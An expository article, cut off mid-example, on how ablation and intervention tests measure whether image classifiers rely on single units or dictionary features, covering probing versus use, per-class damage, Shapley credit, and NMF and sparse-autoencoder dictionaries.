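# Measuring whether a vision network relies on a feature: ablation and intervention tests for single units and dictionary-derived features

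## What it means for a network to rely on a feature

In an ablation or intervention test, the experimenter removes, sets or swaps something inside a trained neural network, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the output changes. In computer vision, the usual purpose is to find out whether the network uses a visual pattern, such as a striped texture or the outline of a wheel, to produce its answer. A network can represent a pattern clearly and still compute its answer from something else, so finding the pattern inside the network does not show that the network uses it.

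### Units, directions and features

Most of these experiments concern image classifiers. A classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The tests are run after training has set the network's weights, and they do not change those weights.

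A vision network turns pixels into logits through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The numbers a layer computes for an image are its activations. A unit, also called a neuron, is one coordinate of the list. In a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, a unit is a channel, the responses of one filter at every position. In a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token, a unit is one entry of that vector. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, and a single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

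"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They preferred the last, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. A test of reliance needs only a candidate unit or direction and its value on each image. Here, the feature is that candidate, and the pattern is what it supposedly responds to in the image.

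The main reason to look beyond single units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units, so that units respond to mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks trained on artificial data. With five features and only two dimensions to store them in, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because an active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

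If a real layer does work this way, we need a method for finding the directions. A dictionary is a set of directions, learned from the activations of many images, such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them in varying amounts. A dictionary feature is one of those directions, together with its amount on each image.

### Encoded and used

A network relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the network's output. Reliance is easily confused with encoding. For example, a feature may have a high value on striped images, or it may be possible to decode the presence of stripes from the layer, which people usually test with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations. Both results show that the layer encodes stripes, but neither shows that the output depends on the feature.

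Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, provide some of the best evidence on encoding. They tested whether a single filter of a convolutional network is enough to capture a concept, mainly using AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Their images came from a collection of over 60,000 with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to whole scenes. For each concept, they compared the best single filter in a layer with a learned weighted combination of the layer's filters on two tasks, marking the pixels that the concept covers and deciding whether it occurs in the image. On the marking task, the combination matched or beat the single filter for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the fifth. On the yes-or-no task, it did so for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer.

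Those percentages slightly overstate the advantage of combinations. A single filter is a combination with one non-zero weight, so in principle a learned combination should never do worse, and the cases where it did mostly involved concepts with few training examples or very small objects. The size of the gains is stronger evidence. For some colours the combination did up to four times as well as a single filter, and in the fifth layer most kinds of concept needed about 50 filters before yes-or-no accuracy levelled off. One filter could also serve several concepts, such as a fifth-layer filter that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

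These results don't show whether the network uses the combinations of activations that Fong and Vedaldi found, because they trained their own probes on the activations and never altered the network. The combination that best detects dogs for a probe may not be the one AlexNet's later layers use to compute the logits of its dog classes.

The information a probe can decode from a network can differ from what the network relies on to classify images. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested a version of AlexNet on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. The network chose the label that matched the texture 32.1% of the time and the label that matched the shape 19.3% of the time. Yet probes on its convolutional layers recovered the shape with 77.9%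 accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. The probes were trained on these hybrid images, while AlexNet was trained on ordinary photographs. This difference illustrates the distinction, because a probe measures what a new classifier could learn to extract from the layers, whether or not AlexNet uses it.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the token left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but replacing a token did change the answer. A token from a two-object image, placed in the run on a one-object image, moved the count from 1 to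 2. The study covers one network, artificial images and 20 image pairs. At the very last layer, the null result is also nearly guaranteed, because a standard vision transformer reads its answer from a separate classification token, which the object tokens can no longer affect. It is still a clear example of information that a probe can read but the network cannot use. The middle-layer result is more surprising because it means that a weak probe score does not prove a feature is irrelevant.

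Controlled tests show the same gap in language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could detect a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) decompose the effects that hidden units in image classifiers have on the output, because activations alone do not reveal the causal processes.

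### A two-unit example

A layer with two units is enough to show the gap. Its activations, a1 and a2, can be negative, and the logit of one class is 3(a1 − a2). When present, feature A adds (1, 1) to the activations and feature B adds (1, −1). On an image with both features, the activations are (2, 0) and the logit is 6.

| Intervention | Activations | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 6 | – |
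| Remove A | (1, −1) | 6 | 0 |
| Remove B | (1, 1) | 0 | −6 |
| Set unit 1 to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | −6 |
| Set unit 2 to zero | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |

A probe can decode A perfectly from the sum a1 + a2, which is 2 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, regardless of B. But the logit depends only on the difference between the units, and A adds the same amount to both, so removing A does not change the logit on any image. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general result as a proposition: for some representations, a readout can recover a variable even though no intervention on that variable changes the classifier's output.

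Unit 1 is harder to interpret. Zeroing it lowers the logit by 6, the same as removing B. An experimenter who knew only this result might conclude that the network relies on everything unit 1 responds to, which would be wrong about A, because unit 1 responds to A as well as B. In an image with A alone, the activations are (1, 1) and the logit is 0. Zeroing unit 1 gives (0, 1) and a logit of −3, so the ablation has an effect even though B is absent and A is irrelevant. A activates both units equally, and their effects on the logit cancel until the ablation removes one of them. The network does depend on unit 1 here, in the sense that its output changes, but the output changes because the ablation upset a balance that no natural image would disturb in this way.

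The example does not involve superposition. It has two features and two units, and the units are mixed only because the features lie at an angle to them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) lists this kind of rotation among several causes of mixed units, so finding a mixed unit is weak evidence that a layer holds more features than units.

### What a claim of reliance has to specify

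A network relies on a feature to the extent that intervening on the feature changes the network's output. The size of this effect is defined only when the inputs, the output measure and the replacement value (what stands in for the feature after its removal) are all specified.

Tests of feature B can give different correct answers because they use different images, output measures or replacement values, and so measure different things. Removing B lowers the logit by 6 on images that contain it, but if one image in a hundred contains it, the average drop over the whole collection is 0.06. If the only rival class has a logit of −10, a fall from 6 to 0 doesn't change the prediction, so counting changed predictions would show no reliance. In the table, removing B means setting its amount to zero. If B is present in half of all images, its average amount is 0.5, and replacing it with that average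 lowers the logit to 3, half the earlier drop.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies similar choices in 26 published methods that explain a model by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effects. The features are mostly inputs, such as pixels or a patient's age, but the choices also apply to features inside a network.

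Covert and colleagues' comparison also separates methods that remove one feature from methods that include one feature by itself. The first kind tests necessity and the second tests sufficiency. For given inputs, a feature is necessary if the output degrades without it, and sufficient if it supports the output when the other features are at their replacement values. B is both, because the logit is 0 without it, and B by itself, with activations (1, −1), gives the full 6.

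A feature is often necessary for an output or sufficient for it, but not both. Suppose a cat logit is 6 when the layer signals fur, whiskers or both, and 0 otherwise. For an image that shows both, removing either feature alone leaves the logit at 6, so single ablations would score both features at zero, even though each is sufficient and removing both reduces the logit to 0. If instead the logit is 6 only when fur and whiskers occur together, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing either one then lowers the logit by 6, so the separate drops add up to 12, twice the logit itself. A zero from an ablation may therefore mean that another feature can produce the same output, and drops from separate ablations are not shares of a total.

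### Units or dictionary features

The case for dictionaries starts from units that are hard to interpret on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a small language model, cites a unit in the vision network Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Fong and Vedaldi argue that at least some concepts must share channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts to tell apart in a complex scene. On this view, interpreting single units may be no more principled than interpreting arbitrary directions, as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) points out. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, learned a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2, a vision transformer whose tokens have 768 units, and found that the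 directions were spread over many units. But the dictionary had more closely aligned directions than would be expected if features were nearly independent, so it is also unsettled how well dictionaries work as an alternative to units.

Defenders of units can answer that unit axes are not arbitrary. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested this on AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer by rotating the activations at random, which mixes the units but preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. A likely reason is that most networks apply the activation function to each unit separately, so it treats the unit axes differently from other directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this explanation. Rotation made the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, less interpretable,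 but it had no such effect in a version without the activation function, which had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. Units also come with the network, whereas a dictionary requires further training. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the features of one popular kind of dictionary are not a unique decomposition of the activations.

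How strong each case is probably depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues expect features to have some tendency to line up with units where an activation function acts on each unit separately, as it does on AlexNet's convolutional channels. They expect no such tendency in the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer, such as DINOv2's tokens.

But nearly all of this evidence concerns what units and directions respond to, and how easily people can interpret them. A dictionary direction with a clear meaning could be another feature A. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit or direction as a hypothesis to test. After finding a selective unit, they suggest checking whether the relevant computation persists in the rest of the layer, and after finding a structure spread over many units, checking whether a few of those units are enough.

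## Removing a single unit and measuring the damage

The most direct way to test whether a network relies on a unit is to remove it and measure how performance changes. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers study brains through the effects of damage. Artificial networks allow much finer damage, because an experimenter can delete exactly one neuron. Most of what people believe about single-unit ablation in vision comes from a few studies published between 2018 and 2021. The first two seemed to contradict each other, mainly because their measures of damage differed.

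### The procedure

The experimenter picks a unit in one layer and, in a convolutional network, sets its output to zero at every image position. The experimenter then runs images not used in training through the altered network and records how far its output differs from that of the intact network. The experimenter restores the unit and repeats the procedure with the next one.

The experimenter does not retrain the network after removing the unit. Retraining could let other units take over its function, and the test would then show whether the network can learn to work without the unit rather than whether it uses the unit now.

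The result can depend on whether the unit's weights or its activations are set to zero. In AlexNet, zeroing a filter's weights and bias makes its output zero. Many later networks follow each convolution with batch normalization, which shifts and rescales every channel using stored averages. In those networks, a filter with zero weights usually still produces a nonzero constant. Setting the activations to zero directly avoids this problem.

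In residual networks such as ResNet-50, it also matters where a channel is zeroed. Each block in these networks adds its result to a copy of its input that arrives through a shortcut. Zeroing a channel inside a block removes only what that block adds, while zeroing it after the addition also removes what earlier blocks put there. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026), which switches off whole blocks, states explicitly that it removes the block's addition and keeps the shortcut active.

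The experimenter also has to choose an output measure. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly, and per-class accuracy is the same share within one class. The logit drop is the fall in one class's score. A logit can fall a long way without changing the prediction, as feature B showed in the two-unit example. The logit drop measures that fall on every image, even when all the logits fall together, whereas accuracy changes only if some predictions change.

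### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked why some networks generalise to new images and others only memorise their training data. They used a small network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. To force memorisation, they shuffled some of the training labels. They then removed units in random order, a few more at each step, and found that accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised more. They also compared 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, trained without shuffled labels, and found that the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

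The dispute began with a second analysis, of class selectivity. For each unit, Morcos and colleagues computed the mean activation for every class and then the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max),

where μ_max is the mean for the class that excites the unit most and μ_−max is the mean over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit with a mean of 4 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest scores 0.6.

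Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and measured the change in test loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct class. They set each unit's activation to zero because replacing it with the unit's mean did more damage. If selective units were more important, removing them should have increased the loss more. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, but nearly all of this effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even be harmful.

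The index has limitations, some of which Morcos and colleagues pointed out. A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which captures this kind of information, and got similar results. The score also depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to five classes and ignores the others scores 0.38 on a ten-class dataset and 0.99 on a thousand-class one, so values from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are hard to compare. Most importantly, selectivity for a class differs from selectivity for a feature. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, and Morcos and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether their result would hold for such units.

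They also tested random directions, because units are only some of the directions in a layer. They added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, and increased it step by step. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels were again more fragile. This supports the finding about memorisation but is much weaker evidence about the importance of any particular direction, because the noise disturbs the whole layer. The test also does not compare units with random directions on equal terms.

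### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit test and also measured accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, a smaller residual network, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. One unit in the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15.

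The two results are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. The 23-point loss in "youth hostel" contributes 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the loss in "bedroom" contributes another 0.04. With 200 test images per class, the network lost 46 correct answers on youth hostels and 30 on bedrooms, out of 73,000 images. Even if removing a unit cut one class's accuracy from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points if no other class were affected.

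The bed unit was fairly typical. In the same layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, and the largest drop was 50 points. But no unit in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The classes that lost accuracy usually matched the images that activated the unit. For example, removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring".

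This match is important evidence because noise would not put waterfalls and fountains together among the largest drops. The size of the largest class drop is biased upwards, since it is the maximum of 365 noisy numbers and would usually be above zero even for a unit with no special role. The bias is worse on ImageNet, where Zhou and colleagues had 50 test images per class, so a single changed answer changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

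Selectivity became a useful predictor once damage was measured per class. Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it did more damage to the class it hurt most. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

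How much a single unit matters also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with channel dropout in the fifth layer, which switches off a random half of that layer's units at each training step. The largest drops in class accuracy from removing a unit became much smaller in that layer and larger in the fourth. Batch normalization also spread class information more thinly across units. Low scores for every unit in a layer may therefore reflect the training method rather than the architecture.

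To measure the combined effect of several units, they removed units greedily, at each step choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, then measuring again. Averaged over classes, removing the first five units in the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet lowered class accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference, which rules out the explanation that removing any ten units would cause such a drop. Measuring again after each removal can also reveal units that seemed unimportant at first but matter once others are removed.

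### Units against random directions

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether removing an arbitrary direction would do the same damage as removing a unit. They rotated a layer's activations at random, set one coordinate of the rotated activations to zero, and rotated back. The inverse rotation undoes the first, so any damage comes from the missing direction. The first *Network Dissection* study had used a similar rotation to count interpretable units, whereas this experiment measured the effect on the network's answers.

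Removing a unit from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer or ResNet18's last stage lowered accuracy on the most affected class more than removing a random direction did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues had to enlarge the graph's scale a thousandfold to make it visible.

This does not prove that the network computes with units, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has four units and only the first responds to bedrooms, so that the activations for a bedroom are (2, 0, 0, 0). Zeroing the first unit removes everything the layer holds about that image. If we rotate the layer so that each new direction weights all four units equally, apart from sign, beginning with (½, ½, ½, ½), the bedroom vector's component along each new direction is 1 or −1. Removing one direction then takes away only a quarter of the vector's squared length.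 Rotation keeps the squared length at 4 but spreads it over all four directions.

If units respond strongly to a few classes, removing a random direction will take a little from many classes, and its worst-hit class will lose less than a unit's would. But the same would be true if the network's real features were directions tilted away from the units, because a random direction would almost certainly miss those too. The experiment shows that unit axes are better than arbitrary axes for finding class-specific damage, but it does not compare units with well-chosen directions, such as those learned from the activations.

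Removing (½, ½, ½, ½) in the example leaves (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). If the activations have already passed through a ReLU, the common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, the later layers receive negative values that did not occur in training. This possible bias should make random directions look more damaging, yet they did less damage, so it probably strengthens the evidence for the result.

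### Necessary and sufficient sets of units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, asked how much of a class's accuracy depends on a small set of units. They removed units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the same 365 scene classes. That layer has 512 units. For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell when each was removed alone. They ranked the units using training images, then used held-out images to measure the damage from removing whole sets. Using the same images for both steps would exaggerate the damage from removing the top-ranked units.

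The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The first column gives the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, on a balanced test where guessing scores 50%. The second gives its accuracy over all 365 classes.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
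| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The third row tests necessity. Without the 20 units, the network is only 3.5 points better than guessing, down from 31.4 when intact, while accuracy over all classes barely changes. The set is therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts, though no single unit in it need be. The last row tests sufficiency. With the other 492 units set to zero, the network keeps 27.7 of the 31.4 points. The 20 units are therefore sufficient for this distinction, but the 2.1% accuracy over all classes shows that they are useless for most others.

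The pattern for ski resorts also held on average across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced average accuracy on the balanced test to 53.0%, while keeping only those units lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

The 20 units were sufficient only as a summary of what the earlier layers had computed, since those layers were all intact. The two-way test is also fairly easy, because a detector of snow and mountains can separate ski resorts from kitchens and offices even if it could not separate them from other snowy places.

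The figures are also on a different scale from those of Zhou and colleagues. A network that never answered "ski resort" would still score 50% on the balanced test, because it would be right on the half of the images that show other scenes. If an ablation makes the network miss ski resorts but doesn't change its answers on other scenes, a fall of 17.4 points on this test means it misses about 35 more of every 100 ski resorts.

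Bau and colleagues also found that units ranked among the four most important for many classes matched recognisable visual concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. A snow detector, for example, is easy to interpret, but it has lower class selectivity than a unit tied to one scene class because it serves several. Morcos and Barrett had told a general audience that interpretable neurons were no more important than confusing ones, but their experiments tested class selectivity, which is a narrower property than interpretability. On a broader measure of interpretability, the evidence from VGG-16 suggests that interpretable units are more important.

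The same kind of removal works on networks that generate images, but the damage is measured differently. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The number of tree pixels in the pictures fell by 53.3%, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been.

### Sharing credit among units

Ranking units by the damage each does alone can go wrong when units work together. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. Let N be the set of units and V(S) the network's performance when only the units in S are working. The credit for unit i is

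φ_i = (1/|N|) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(|N|−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(|N|−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Put the units back into an empty network one at a time, in random order, and note how much performance improves when unit i arrives. Its credit is the average improvement over all orders. Single-unit ablation looks only at the case where i arrives last.

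In the earlier cat logit example, when either fur or whiskers is enough, single ablations score both at zero. But each has a Shapley value of 3, because each is added first in half the orderings and then raises the logit by the full 6. When both are needed, each value is again 3, because the unit added second accounts for the whole increase. The values sum to 6 in both cases, so they are shares of a total. But because the two cases get identical scores, an experimenter cannot tell from Shapley values alone whether two units are substitutes or work only together.

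Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and removed filters by fixing them at their mean output. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. In the layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but removing a small set of units chosen from across the whole network, many of them in early layers, can eliminate most of it.

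They also computed values for single classes. For "carousel", removing the top ten filters left class accuracy at 20%, compared with 64% for ten filters chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method. Removing a class's filters left overall accuracy intact, partly because they had first excluded the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. With only 25 test images per class, each image counts for four percentage points of class accuracy.

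The ranking of filters also depends on the performance measure. Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by how much each one helped an attacker fool the network with tiny changes to the image, and these scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the ordinary accuracy scores.

Calculating exact Shapley values would require testing every subset of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters, so "Neuron Shapley" sampled random orders for removing them. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random is enough to break the network, and the method treated every later removal in that order as having no effect. This made the computation feasible, although it still took 21 hours on 100 machines. It also means that a filter usually earns credit only when it is among the first 1,500 or so removed, which happens in roughly one order in eleven. The score therefore mainly describes a filter's importance in an intact or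 slightly damaged network, and the many smaller subsets in the formula hardly affect it.

### Training networks with less selective units

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on its selective units, but not that it had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to develop such units by changing how they learn. They added the units' average class selectivity to the training loss, with an adjustable weight, to lower or raise selectivity, then measured how well the trained network classified images.

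Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around two points. The conference version of their paper, *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2021), added experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. There, reducing the mean selectivity index in ResNet18 from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its starting level when the index reached about 0.12, and fell below it as the index decreased further. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy at every strength they tried.

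A network could satisfy this training penalty by moving its selectivity into combinations of units, where an index computed on single units would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also generally fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. But in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum hardly changed. This exception deserves more attention, because the clearest ablation results of Zhou and Bau come from the last convolutional layers. In such layers, a network may be able to keep class-selective directions without class-selective units.

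Their results do not overturn the earlier ablations, because retraining produces a different network and so cannot show what the original one relied on. VGG-16 may depend on its snow detector even though another network could recognise ski resorts without one. Leavitt and Morcos fairly object that ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit present, and that copies of the same information in other units can hide the unit's importance.

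### Vision research since 2025

Recent work has mostly continued to study individual classes or images and moved away from overall accuracy. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) looks for sets of neurons that run through all the layers of a vision transformer, and finds that images of the same class tend to share them. Melander and colleagues used a gradient method to estimate how much each channel in selected blocks of ResNet-50 contributed to the top logit on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. The contributions this method assigns add up to the output.

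Random controls are also still in use. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removes connected groups of units that together represent a visual concept. In vision transformers, this lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for removing the same number of random units. The study measured logit drops in convolutional networks but accuracy in transformers, on the grounds that layer normalization, which rescales each token's activations, can shrink logit differences while still affecting the final decision. A comparison between the two kinds of network needs the same measure for both.

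When there are many units to screen, researchers now often use gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each unit instead of ablating it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses such estimates to pick, for each class, the 50 units in a transformer's last block whose replacement by their mean would change the class logit most. It then measures how selective those units are. Morcos and colleagues had correlated selectivity with importance over all units, including the many that hardly matter. If the estimates are accurate, picking the important units first gives a clearer picture of how selective the units that matter are.

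Other studies have changed what gets removed. *Do ResNets Route?* tries every combination of residual blocks on each image, which means 256 versions of ResNet-18 and 65,536 of ResNet-34. This captures all the interactions that Shapley sampling can only approximate, but it is feasible only because the networks have 8 and 16 blocks. A layer of 512 units would have 2^512 combinations. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) instead samples combinations of units, favouring those that leave the network accurate, and scores each unit by how consistently the successful combinations keep or remove it. Because a unit can score high either way, a high score must be checked to see whether the unit was usually kept or removed. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removes individual weights, grouped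 by size, and then retrains the network to test whether it can recover.

Units have also become harder to interpret. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested whether units in the final layer respond to the absence of a pattern. It pasted the patch that excited a unit least into images and compared the effect with that of random patches. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. A significant effect may be small, and the test does not show that the classifier uses the information. Still, if a unit is active partly because a pattern is missing from the image, researchers cannot attribute all the damage from removing the unit to the loss of the pattern that excites it.

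The word "unit" has grown broader. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applies it to any single number a network computes from its input, including how strongly a direction or dictionary feature is present. A dictionary feature has no channel of its own to set to zero, because what it adds to the activations is spread over many channels that other features also use.

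## Building a dictionary and removing one of its features

To remove a dictionary feature, an experimenter first has to learn a dictionary and then decide what counts as taking a feature out. Both choices affect the measured damage. Most dictionaries in vision research come from non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) or from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Either method approximates an activation vector x by a sum

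x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_k d_k,

where d_i is a direction and z_i is its coefficient on that input. The product z_i d_i is the feature's contribution to the activations. The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activations that the sum fails to rebuild.

### Non-negative matrix factorization

NMF starts from a table of activations A, with one row per image and one column per unit. It looks for a table of coefficients Z and a table of directions D that minimise

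‖A − ZDᵀ‖_F, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For n images, p units and k directions, A is n × p, Z is n × k and D is p × k, so each column of D is one direction. Since no entry can be negative, features can add to each other but never cancel, and many entries tend to end up at or near zero.

Finding the best Z and D together is computationally hard, and the answer is generally not unique. But if we fix one of them, finding the other is a convex least-squares problem, so solvers alternate between updating Z and updating D until they reach a local minimum.

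Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) used NMF in *CRAFT* to explain image classifiers one class at a time. They collected the images the network assigned to a class, including its mistakes, because they wanted to explain the network's decisions rather than the human labels. They took random crops of these images, resized them and recorded the activations, averaging each channel over all positions in convolutional networks. They then applied NMF to these averages to get the dictionary. For the class "chain saw", the crops that most strongly activated the features of a ResNet-50 variant showed the engine and the blade, but also human heads, jeans, vegetation and tree trunks.

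To decompose a new image, the experimenter keeps D fixed and solves for the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the image's activations. The experimenter must do this separately at each position to run the later convolutional layers, because those layers take a value at every position as input.

Dictionaries of this kind are usually small. Following CRAFT's recommendations, Colin and colleagues learned ten directions from 300 images for each unit in their study.

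### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used a common form:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, turns the activation vector into a longer list of numbers. After the ReLU, the result f(x) is the sparse code, and its entries are the coefficients z_i. The columns of the decoder, W_dec, are the directions d_i, which Stevens and colleagues kept at length one. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Training minimises

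‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x),

so a larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a larger reconstruction error. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients on each input.

An SAE can have many features active at once. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on layer 6 of DINOv2. On average, 552 features were active on each 768-unit token, and the SAEs still left 10.5% of the layer's variance unexplained.

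NMF suits layers that end in a ReLU because their activations are never negative, which is why Colin and colleagues chose it. They note that SAE training is sensitive to its settings, and that an SAE can learn directions with negative entries, which could not occur on their own in such a layer. The negative entries seem to me more a question of interpretation than a fatal flaw, since a feature can lower a unit's value while other features keep the total above zero.

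SAEs suit transformers better than standard NMF, which cannot handle the negative values in transformer tokens. They also scale better. Stevens and colleagues trained theirs on 100 million activation vectors and obtained 24,576 features. Computing the coefficients for a new image takes one pass through the encoder. However, retraining an SAE from another random seed gives different features.

### Subtraction, projection and rebuilding

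There are three common ways to remove feature i. Subtraction takes away its contribution and leaves everything else in place:

x′ = x − z_i d_i.

Projection removes everything that lies along the feature's direction, regardless of which feature put it there. For a direction of length one,

x′ = x − (x · d_i) d_i.

Rebuilding sets the feature's coefficient to zero and passes the dictionary's reconstruction to the later layers in place of the original activations:

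x′ = x̂ − z_i d_i.

An example with two units shows how they differ. Let d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose an image has coefficients 2 and 1. If the dictionary is exact, the activations are 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Let the logit be the sum of the two activations, which is 3.4.

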